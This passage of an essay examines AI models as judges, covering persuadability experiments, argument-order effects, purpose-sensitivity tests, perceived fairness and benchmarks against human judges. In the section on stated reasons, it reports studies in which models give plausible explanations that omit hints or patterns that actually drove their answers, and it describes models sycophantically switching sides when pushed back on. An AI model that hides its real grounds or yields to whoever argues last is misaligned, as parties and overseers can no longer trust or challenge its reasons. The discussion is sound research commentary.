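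Posner and Saran lean towards conscience, concluding that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*). Their main evidence is the comparison with students. They argue that a model that decides like a student is a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do. Posner made the same point in his 2026 lecture when he asked whether you would want law students to be judges.

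This argument is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness without being better at every part of the job. Experience can also teach bad habits, such as trusting first impressions too readily. And a student given a file of legal materials by a professor will naturally treat it as an exam in which the task is to use them, and GPT-4o may have done the same.

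An older argument for departing from rules comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be written in general terms, he observed, and these sometimes give the wrong result in a particular case. Equity corrects the law in such a case by having the judge decide as the legislator would have decided if present. Aristotle compared it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to the shape of the stone. In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. One judge wrote a dissent arguing that the court had no power to add an exception.

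In other cases the law does not settle the answer, so there is nothing to depart from. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) reprints an abstract that identifies three such situations. The case may be too novel for existing law to have anticipated it, the legal standard may be too imprecise to settle whether the facts meet it, or the judge may have to weigh things that have no common measure. Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that computation cannot replace judgment here, because the values behind the law are themselves contested and changing. That is a good reason to doubt that a score such as GPT-5's 100% means anything in such cases, where nobody can mark the answers. It is a weaker reason to think that a model could not produce a defensible answer, since a human judge has no settled law to apply either.

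Mercy is harder to justify than equity. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy poses a dilemma. If a merciful judge gives an offender less punishment because this offender deserves less, the judge is just doing justice carefully. If the judge gives less than the offender deserves, the judge is failing to do the job the public appointed them to do. Martha Nussbaum replies in *Equity and Mercy* (1993) that a judge who follows the whole story of how someone came to commit a crime, as a reader follows a character in a novel, will often find reasons for leniency that a bare list of aggravating and mitigating factors leaves out. Nathalie Smuha bases an ideal of judging on Nussbaum's later book *Poetic Justice*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), this ideal requires some inherently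 human virtues as well as knowledge of the law.

In *Poetic Justice*, Nussbaum argues that the only emotions that may guide a judge are those of a well-informed spectator with no stake in the case. Liking Horvat better than Vuković probably would not qualify.

### Do models see beyond the text?

If models applied only the literal words of a rule, they would be incapable even of Aristotle's kind of equity. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using everyday rules. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the opposite. Another scenario uses the rule "no vehicles in the park", which H. L. A. Hart made famous in 1958.

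In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated how strongly they agreed that each person in the scenarios had broken the rule. Nunes and colleagues also wrote new scenarios after the models' training had ended, to check that the models were not repeating published results from memory. The rule's text and purpose both affected every model's ratings. In the new scenarios, violating the text raised agreement by about 2.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and going against the purpose raised it by about 2.4 to 3.2. People and all four models gave the text slightly less weight in the new scenarios than in the old ones.

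GPT-4o, the model that ignored Horvat's remorse, was one of the four, so it does look beyond the wording of a rule. This suggests that it distinguishes between considerations lawyers can openly argue about, such as a rule's purpose, and those they can't, such as whether the defendant's character changes the definition of a crime. Later experiments brought the number of models to 13. More reasoning effort made no detectable difference to most of them, but it led GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 to give more weight to purpose. This makes it less likely that models will simply become more literal as they improve.

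However, the experiments do not test the hardest cases. Someone who decides that a guide dog does not break the rule has removed the conflict by interpretation. Interpretation cannot remove the conflict over the cap on damages, because the cap is meant to limit what injured people recover, and applying it to a badly injured person does that. A judge who thinks the result unjust has to act against both the text and the purpose. A model that is sensitive to purpose can make Aristotle's correction, in which the judge helps the legislator, but that sensitivity is little evidence of whether it would ever defy the legislator.

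### Law's official story

According to the University of Chicago Law School's report of his lecture, Posner says models are formalists because they learn the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to what actually influenced the judges. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, a program trained on the judges' written reasons would have learned that they cared about precedent and policy, when their decisions varied with the defendant.

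In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Jurors who wanted to spare a thief often valued the goods at 39 shillings, and William Blackstone called this sort of undervaluation "pious perjury". A program trained on the trial records would learn that the goods were worth 39 shillings, because the records don't show that the jurors were lying or why. It might then apply the death penalty whenever the true value was higher, and so depart from the practice it was trained to follow.

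But the official story is not purely formalist. Law reports and textbooks include *Riggs v Palmer* and many other decisions in which judges openly made exceptions and explained them. A model trained on this material can learn the kinds of departure that judges are willing to defend in public. It cannot so easily learn the kinds they conceal. Whether that is a loss depends on the case. The jurors' lie saved lives, but the judges' unspoken preference for Horvat gave Vuković nothing he could challenge on appeal.

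### Telling principle from favouritism

The seventeenth-century lawyer John Selden complained that equity in England varied with the conscience of each Lord Chancellor, as if each Chancellor's foot were the standard measure of length. Over the next two centuries, the Chancellors answered this criticism by turning equity into a body of precedents, which made it more predictable and more like the ordinary law it was supposed to correct.

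An experiment could test whether an exception is principled or a favour. When an exception is principled, the judge can state the reason for it, the reason relates to why the rule would produce an unjust result, and the judge would make the same exception for an unpleasant person. The court in *Riggs* meets all three conditions, since it gave its reason and would presumably have applied it to any murderous heir. The judges in the war-crimes appeal appear to meet none. Their reasons did not mention the defendants, the differences between the defendants had nothing to do with the disputed rule, and the less likeable man did worse.

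The accident case is less clear. Sympathy had no effect, so judges who avoided the cap were not doing it to help a likeable plaintiff. They may have had a general reason, such as thinking the cap unjust to anyone who was badly hurt. But defendants could fairly call the same habit a bias towards plaintiffs, and Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, found some evidence of such a bias in real accident cases in both federal and state courts. A general reason also does not by itself give a judge the authority to avoid the cap, because the legislature had considered how much injured people should recover and had chosen a limit.

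Neither experiment varied how unjust the rule was. Testing this would require two versions of a case file, one in which applying the rule causes slight hardship and one in which it produces a grotesque result, with the likeability of the parties varied separately. A judge with a sense of equity would respond to the injustice but not to the likeability. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ignored factors that should not have counted, or followed a law that was at worst ungenerous, so the experiments don't show what they would do if the rule let a murderer inherit from his victim.

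If every court used a model that passed such a test, its exceptions, like its errors, would still apply to every similar case at once, unlike those of a human judge. An exception on that scale would in effect amend the law, and the amendment would come from the model's developer, who was not elected to make law.

Judges who dislike a rule can also apply it and say openly that they object. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told her co-author Nancy Rapoport that bankruptcy judges have a limited ability to "do equity", but that when the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it." She may then add a footnote explaining that a higher court's authority binds her, or urge that court to reconsider. In 2004 Paul Cassell, a federal judge in Utah, had to sentence Weldon Angelos, a first-time offender who had carried a gun while selling marijuana, to 55 years in prison. Cassell called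 the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", but imposed it and asked the President to commute it.

A court could likewise ask a model to apply the rule and tell a human judge when the result seems unjust. This would keep the power to make exceptions with someone whose decision the parties can appeal. But a warning helps the defendant only if someone with the power to act on it does so. Angelos, for example, did not leave prison until 2016, twelve years after Cassell's request.

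## A fair hearing, real reasons and the trust of the parties

In the earlier example, Judge F gave all twelve burglars the right sentence but decided before hearing the defence. Letting the defence speak first would not fix this if nothing it said could change the sentence, because a hearing requires a judge who is open to persuasion. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of settling things because the people affected can present proofs and reasoned arguments, and that whatever destroys the meaning of this participation destroys adjudication.

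A judge can also be too open to persuasion. One who always agrees with whoever spoke last, or spoke best, lets the advocates decide the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to measure where models fall between these extremes.

### Four advocates and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis used 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Competent lawyers disagree about such cases, so argument should matter more in them than in easy ones. Four models of differing ability (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case.

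Twenty judges then decided the cases. Some were different models, and some were the same model with more or less reasoning. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. The two arguments always came from different advocates and appeared in random order.

Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, a judge who ignored the arguments would give any two advocates about half the wins each. Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from half:

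p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases the two advocates won against each other, and n is the number they argued. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, p₂ is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5. To get a judge's average persuadability, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of cases.

The table gives results for six of the twenty judges. The last column comes from a separate test in which the judge first decided without any arguments and then saw one argument for the other side.

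| Judge | Average persuadability | Wins for the better advocate in the most unequal pair | Results that changed with the order of the arguments | Switched sides after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
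| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Average persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the twenty judges. Even a judge who ignored the arguments would score about 0.04, because each pair of advocates met only about 100 times and the formula counts a lucky streak by either advocate as persuadability. All the judges responded to the quality of the advocate more than chance would explain.

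A low score can have two different causes. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions seem to be stable, since a single opposing argument rarely changed them. GPT-5 nano scored even lower, but it switched sides 82% of the time when given only one advocate's argument. Apparently any argument can sway it, so when given two it cannot tell which is better. A court that chose its model by this score alone might pick the worst judge in the table because it looked the most independent.

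### The order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order by swapping which side came first in the cases that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had argued against each other. Between 11% and 58% of results changed, depending on the judge. Tossing a coin for each decision would change about 50%. Eight judges ruled significantly more often for one position than the other. Mistral Small, for example, ruled for the first side only 35% of the time.

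Some of these changes are random, because a model can decide the same file differently each time. Suttle and Lillis estimated this randomness from runs without any arguments, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to a case 97% of the time. Two such runs would disagree in at most 6% of cases, so order probably explains most of Claude's 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, and its 11% may have nothing to do with order. The comparison is rough because a model might be more or less consistent once it has read the arguments.

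A court could deal with this problem at little expense by running every case with the arguments in both orders and sending it to a human judge if the results differ. This would catch decisions that depend on the order, but not those that depend on who wrote the arguments.

### Substance or style

An advocate may win by finding a legal point that the other side missed, or by making the same points in better prose. A judge should respond to the first much more than to the second. To separate the two effects, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If GPT-4o lost to GPT-5.1 mainly because it missed good points, the summary should have closed much of the gap. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the better advocate's share of wins fell a little, from 72% to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the gap widened a little. Average persuadability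 fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of these falls was significant.

Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, giving the summary to only one side. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, winning 56–68% of the time when GPT-4o argued and 51–59% when GPT-5.1 did. Legal substance therefore affects who wins, but most of the difference between a strong and a weak advocate seems to come from how they choose, order and phrase their points.

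Models should recognise sound arguments more reliably in a legal system they know well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuadability was 0.20 in the US cases and 0.07 in the Irish ones, and 0.07 is about what chance would produce in a sample this small. Good arguments about Irish law may not sway the model, but with only five cases from each country, the difference may equally be due to which cases Suttle and Lillis used.

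Some of the models' preferences look easy to exploit. The Qwen models ruled 55–59% of the time for the advocate who made more separate points, whereas Gemini 3 Pro ruled 55–57% of the time for the one who made fewer. A law firm that knew which model a court used could privately test drafts on that model and file the one that won most often.

Human readers did not clearly agree with the models about which arguments were more persuasive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. Both ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last, as the models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and about 90 would be expected by chance, so their ratings are too unreliable to show that the models' rankings are wrong.

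### When one party has a worse lawyer, or none

When GPT-5.1 judged the most unequal pair of advocates, the better one won 72% of the time and the worse one 28%, whichever side they argued. Swapping the two would therefore have changed the winner in at least 44% of these cases, and in at least 79% with DeepSeek as judge. These cases had divided experienced judges. The effect should be much smaller where the law is clear, though people most need a lawyer in hard cases.

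Even the weakest advocate here wrote fluent legal English, so a person without a lawyer could be at a greater disadvantage. A party who files no argument is even worse off, because the judge receives only the other side's argument. DeepSeek, Mistral Small and GPT-5 nano changed their initial view in at least three-quarters of cases after reading one opposing argument.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides more often when the opposing argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer (55% of the time) than when the same kind of argument came in a fresh request (11%). Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. A court that showed the parties a draft ruling and let only the loser comment would create similar conditions.

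Having a lawyer already makes a difference before human tribunals. Sargeant's (2026) evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, cites a study of 1,208 age discrimination decisions by British employment tribunals. Claimants with legal representation won 46.5% of the time, compared with 34.7% of all claimants. Part of this gap must come from lawyers turning down weak claims.

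AI could also reduce the disadvantage by improving weak arguments more than strong ones. Sargeant describes an experiment in which American law students wrote essays with GPT-4's help. The weakest students rose by about 45 percentile points and the best fell by about 20. But if a tenant uses a free model and the landlord's firm pays for a better one, the tenant is in the same position as a party represented by GPT-4o against an opponent represented by GPT-5.1.

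Suttle and Lillis leave open how persuadable a judge should be. They call this a political question, because it depends on how a society wants its courts to treat people who argue badly. A judge must be somewhat persuadable, since it should change course when an advocate points out a binding precedent. But a court could reasonably refuse to use a model whose decisions change when a different advocate makes the same legal points.

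### Defendants who speak for themselves

In a criminal trial, a defendant may speak as well as the lawyers. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how models respond, using a benchmark called JuryBench. It consists of 500 invented US criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Twenty models played jurors with a range of backgrounds and political views. Each juror decided each case with and without a statement of about fifteen sentences in which the defendant explained the act, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy. Wu rated the severity of each verdict from 0, for not guilty, to 15, and defined the effect of a statement as

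statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

A positive number means that the defendant's statement helped. Depending on the model, the statement left the verdict unchanged in 68–86% of decisions. For 15 of the 20 models, it hurt the defendant on average. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 14% of decisions and more lenient in 8%, while Gemini 3 Flash became harsher in 5% and more lenient in 15%. GPT-5.5 became harsher about as often as it became more lenient, about 9% of the time each, which is consistent with random variation.

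Neither result is unfair in itself. A statement can contain an admission, which is proper evidence against the person who makes it. In one case, a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash acquitted a woman of concealing a murder weapon after she explained that she had feared retaliation against her family. That is a possible defence, which a juror should consider. But most of the statements combined legal explanations with emotional appeals, so an unchanged verdict could come from a juror who rightly ignored the emotion or from one who ignored the whole statement. To distinguish the two, a test would need one version of the statement that adds a defence in unemotional language and another that adds only emotion.

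The more troubling result is that, in most models, a defendant's statement helped more when Wu scored the defendant's background as a better match for the juror's politics. No model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. However, Wu had told the models to play people with particular politics, so they may have been acting out a stereotype of partisan jurors. A court would not assign its model a political identity, and the experiment provides little evidence of how a model would respond without one.

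### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A losing party needs to know why the judge rejected its argument. In an interview study of 20 judges that Sargeant summarises, judges in Germany saw this as a constitutional limit on opaque AI tools, because parties have a right to understand the reasons for a decision and challenge them. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise base a right to explanation on the parties' ability to contest decisions.

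Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the decision. A model writes one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. Reasons written after the model names the winner therefore cannot have caused that choice. Reasons written first can influence the choice, but something they never mention may have shaped both the reasons and the choice.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions that included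 hints about the answer. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

The effect of argument order suggests that the same thing can happen in legal decisions. For some judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the order of the briefs determined the result, though no competent opinion would give that order as a ground for the ruling. They also noticed a cruder failure, in which a model's reasoning occasionally supported one party but the model named the other as the winner. Wu's procedure removed such contradictions by asking the model to check each verdict against its reasons and decide again if they conflicted. A court could do the same, but making the reasons and the verdict agree would not make the reasons faithful.

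A party who appeals a decision needs to know the real reason for it. Suppose a model rules against a tenant on the ground that the tenant gave notice too late, and the tenant proves on appeal that the notice was on time. If lateness produced the decision, correcting the fact will change the result. If something else did, the model may rule for the landlord again and give another plausible reason, and the tenant will have used the appeal to refute a ground that had no effect on the decision.

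Human judges can also conceal or misunderstand their own reasons, as suggested by the war-crimes experiment, where the judges' opinions did not mention the defendants' characteristics. With a model, the tenant's lawyer could test the stated reason as one would test a suspected bias, by changing one fact, here the date of the notice, and running the case again many times. But the lawyer would need the same version of the model, and companies regularly withdraw old versions. Google, for example, retired Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could test the effect of order. A court that wants the parties to be able to challenge its model's reasons has to secure access to that version until the last appeal is over.

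In Shenzhen, the judge decides first and the model then drafts the reasons. The draft cannot be a faithful account of the decision unless the judge tells the model the real grounds for it.

### Should persuasive opinions be enough?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that none of this should matter. He thinks we should in principle accept a program as a judge if its opinions regularly beat those of human judges in writing competitions and it is adequately protected against hacking, even though no human judgment lies behind the opinions. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes the proposal as a legal version of the Turing test, evaluated by a panel of people. It also reports Volokh's argument that there is little reason to prefer human judges once they have proved to write worse opinions than the program.

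The proposal is attractive because nobody can look inside a human judge's head. We already assess judges largely by their written work, and holding a machine to a stricter test needs a justification. The panel would have to judge without knowing who wrote what. Sargeant describes a Czech experiment in which 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness of legal documents out of five. People had written all of the documents, but the average rating was 4.69 for those labelled "human" and 4.21 for those labelled "AI".

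Eric Posner has doubts about AI judges that Volokh's test does not address. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner accepted that models write polished opinions but said "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also said that judges belong to a hierarchy of courts that respond to one another and to political pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce. For close cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But by his own account, human opinions are also an official story that may hide the real motives. The doubt about motives therefore cannot by itself favour human judges, and the argument for them has to rest on what happens after the decision.

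Volokh's test has a gap regardless of anyone's motives. A model could toss a coin in every hard case, write a superb opinion for whichever side won, and still win the competition. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested did something similar. They gave contradictory answers to the same question, and a legal expert found the analysis sound on both sides. A panel that reads one opinion per case cannot detect this. It would have to read several opinions from the same model on the same case, including some with the arguments in a different order, and reject a model that wrote equally well for both parties.

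The proviso about hacking also needs to cover parties who adjust their briefs to suit the court's model, since they may choose the result without breaking into anything.

Grimmelmann and colleagues call interpretation by current models "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive facade with nothing behind it. They object that putting words on a page is not in itself a legitimate act of legal interpretation, and that supporters of the practice have not explained what else is needed. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects persuasiveness to become weaker evidence of a judge's thought. When a well-argued opinion took days to write, its quality was some sign that a judge had thought about the case. If AI makes such opinions quick to produce, Re expects courts to defend their legitimacy with better rhetoric and the public to become more cynical to avoid being fooled.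 If Re is right, Volokh's competition will become less informative as models get better at winning it.

### How fair the procedure seems

People's trust in a court depends on more than its opinions, which few of them read. Since the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people accept decisions, including unfavourable ones, more readily when they think the procedure was fair. He identifies four elements of a fair procedure. Voice is the chance to tell one's side. Neutrality means the judge applies rules consistently and without prejudice. Respect means courtesy and attention to the person's rights. Trustworthiness means people believe the judge sincerely wants to do the right thing.

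A model can read all the testimony a party wants to write and remain polite throughout. Trustworthiness is harder to apply to a model, because it concerns the judge's motives and it is unclear whether a model has any.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to rate the fairness of proceedings in short invented stories about a consumer refund, bail or a criminal sentence. The stories varied in whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both. An AI judge that held a hearing scored about as well as a human judge who did not. Matching a human judge who holds no hearing is a low standard wherever the law already entitles people to one.

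Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness explained the preference for humans better than doubts about whether the judge had listened or understood. If so, good evidence of a model's accuracy might reduce the preference. But the analysis was exploratory, and the participants were guessing at accuracy from a few paragraphs.

In Britain, people have judged tribunals less fair even when AI only assists the judge. Sargeant reports two experiments on tribunals that hear appeals about welfare benefits. In the first, with 1,186 people, 57.9% agreed that the ordinary process ensured fairness, but only 21.7% agreed when AI summarised the case documents for the judge. In the second, with 1,242 people, agreement fell from 23.3% to 14.5% when AI recorded and summarised the hearing. The drop within each experiment is more informative than the levels, because ratings of the ordinary process differed so much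 between the two experiments that they must depend heavily on how the researchers described it or asked about it.

Reactions to judges' use of AI vary. A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk and those informed by an AI clerk. In an American survey of 1,800 people, participants gave the lowest ratings to judges who relied entirely on AI. However, Black participants gave somewhat higher ratings overall for legitimacy and procedural justice than white or Hispanic participants did. The researchers suggest that people who think the existing courts are biased may see AI as a possible correction.

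Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining a case. Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or close to the British justice system, 27 of them already in use, and found published evaluations for only seven. The government produced three of those evaluations, for tools it had developed itself, and a vendor commissioned another. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose own cases went through an AI-assisted process in a British justice setting.

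### Is feeling fairly treated evidence of fairness?

A follow-up to the robot court experiments suggests that perceived fairness can be poor evidence of actual fairness. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a third kind of judge, a person who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. The 7,651 participants on average rated this arrangement about as fair as a purely human judge, even when the person barely looked at the recommendation and so left the decision to the algorithm in practice. Among Black liberals, it removed only part of the difference between human and AI judges. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed system look legitimate.

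Experience does not necessarily correct such impressions. Sargeant describes a small American study in which 15 people used an AI tool for legal help. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although the tool invented cases and sent people to the wrong jurisdiction.

Being heard can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some participants state their views only after the experimenter had decided what work they had to do. These participants rated the procedure as less fair than did those who were heard before the decision, but fairer than did those who had no say. Judge F could therefore improve the burglars' opinion of the court by listening politely after fixing their sentences. A model could do the same for every defendant with very little computation, by writing a courteous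 paragraph about each argument when none of the arguments could change the result.

Some of this approval may be justified. The UK Supreme Court held in Osborn's case that a hearing also shows respect for the person. People are well placed to say whether a court treated them with respect, and they know what they tried to tell it. If a model's summary leaves out a tenant's main point, the tenant may be the first to notice.

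A party who sees only one file cannot detect inconsistency or bias, or tell from a well-written judgment whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A court should therefore ask parties specific questions, such as whether the judgment answered their main argument. Complaints are a reason to review the file, but high satisfaction is much less informative. To find out whether the hearing could have affected the decision, the court has to give the model the same case with a better or worse argument and see whether the decision changes.

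## Comparing a model with human judges

A court that ran all these tests on a model would have a list of the model's faults. To decide whether to use the model, the court also needs to know how its own judges would do, because human judges have faults of the same kinds and someone has to decide the cases. Comparing their accuracy requires a benchmark that is fair to both.

### Four benchmarks

Past court sentences, which Hu and colleagues used, are the easiest benchmark to obtain, but they reflect any bias the courts had. A model that copied a biased court exactly would appear to have no error.

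Past sentences also depend on who happened to hear the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted programs to individual judges' decisions and found that most of the judges were not consistent with one another. If judges' sentences b scatter around the right sentence r with a standard deviation of σ, a model that gives the sentence y has

mean squared error = (y − r)² + σ²

Even a model that always gave the right sentence would have an error of σ² when compared with a single judge. In the 1981 survey of American federal judges, σ was about 3.4 years, so such a model would typically have differed from the judge by 3.4 years. A second judge would have had an error of 2σ², typically differing from the first by 4.8 years. Hu and colleagues' models missed by 65 months on average, but nobody has measured how much Chinese judges differ on the same case, so it is unclear how much of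 the 65 months comes from the models' mistakes rather than from disagreement among judges.

Giving the judges and the model the same case file avoids this problem, but such experiments are artificial and small. In the road-accident case, 61 federal judges followed the law about 52% of the time, and with so few judges the true figure could be from 40% to 65%. Running the model a thousand times would not narrow that range, and would show only how the model handles one accident.

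A third benchmark is the majority view of a panel of judges. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, defends it with the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each of nine judges independently has a probability p of being right, then

P(majority right) = Σ_{k=5}^{9} C(9, k) p^k (1 − p)^(9−k)

If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, so a model that reproduced the majority's decisions would be right more often than a typical member of the panel. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, because majority voting corrects individual mistakes but reinforces those that most judges share.

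Choosing a model by its agreement with a panel of human judges also hides reasonable minority views. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and 26 models graded the same answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, two examiners adopted one coherent reading and the third adopted another. Twenty-two of the models gave grades in or near the majority's range. A developer who chose the model that agreed best with the panel would get the majority's reading, even if the third examiner was right.

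The last benchmark, legal correctness, works only for questions with a clear answer. Hasday's example is baseball, where everyone accepts that a radar system calls balls and strikes more accurately than human umpires, who get about 8% of calls wrong. But even these calls can be judged by two standards, the written rule and the umpires' usual practice. A pitch that barely clips the bottom of the three-dimensional strike zone is arguably a strike under the rule, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. The machine's accuracy depends on which standard is used, and lawyers disagree about the same choice when they argue over formalism.

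For harder questions, Hasday proposes testing whether a model matches appeal judges' decisions better than trial judges do. This could work for points of law that appeal courts decide afresh, but it would work badly for sentencing, because appeal courts often uphold sentences they would not have chosen if the trial judge stayed within the permitted range. The parties also choose which cases to appeal, so the sample would not represent the trial courts' ordinary work.

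### What judges see and what files leave out

Human judges and models rarely work from the same information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the difference for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend:

machine's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is what the records contain, such as age and previous convictions. U is what the judge can see but the records leave out, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, including the judge's fatigue and features of the defendant's demeanour that predict little. The judge's extra information therefore helps only if the judge can separate U from ε.

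Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 American bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority of the judges outperformed an algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address hardly predicted misconduct. Judges may use less information than they think. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

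The same framework separates three questions about a tool: how well it predicts what it is supposed to predict (its validity), whether it predicts better than a judge does, and whether judges decide better with its advice. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another, since a valid tool can predict less accurately than a judge, and judges can ignore a tool that predicts better than they do.

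Most of the evidence concerns validity. A review of six tools used before trial found that they gave a person who later misbehaved a higher risk score than one who did not 64–73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The tools do have predictive power, but a judge could still be much more or less accurate.

JudiFair tests language models on something close to validity, because it compares the sentences they give with those the courts gave and has no separate human result. A court wrote each of its files after the hearing, so the files mix X with the parts of U that the judge thought worth recording. A model that had to decide before anyone wrote a judgment would not have that information.

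### The missing outcomes

Comparing judges with a machine is difficult even for bail, which seems the easiest case because the law requires judges to make a prediction that can later be checked. A court finds out what released defendants do, but never what jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) ran into this difficulty when they made the comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and *The Selective Labels Problem* treats it in general form.

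Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 80, and 16 of them (20%) fail to return to court. If a program recommended releasing all 100, the court's records could not show how many would fail to return, because they don't show what the 20 jailed defendants would have done. Applying the 20% rate to everyone gives 20 failures, which is about right if the judge jailed those 20 on a whim. But if the judge jailed them because of something alarming at the hearing, and 12 of them would have fled, there would be 28 failures.

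Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this because defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants. Random assignment makes the two groups alike. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 800. The program then selects the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and counts them as jailed. Researchers can compare the remaining 800, whose behaviour after release is on record, with the strict judge's 800. The method doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions.

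In the 2018 version of the study, which Hasday quotes, the program could have cut crime by 14.4–24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 18.5–41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail could also have fallen.

The judges mainly went wrong with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. A program that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it learned their usual practice without their day-to-day inconsistency.

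Judges may also pursue aims that the program ignores. For example, a judge may correctly assess a defendant as risky but release them so they can keep a job. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their results held after some adjustments for such aims. Bail law limits what judges may consider, but in sentencing they must also consider deterrence and just punishment.

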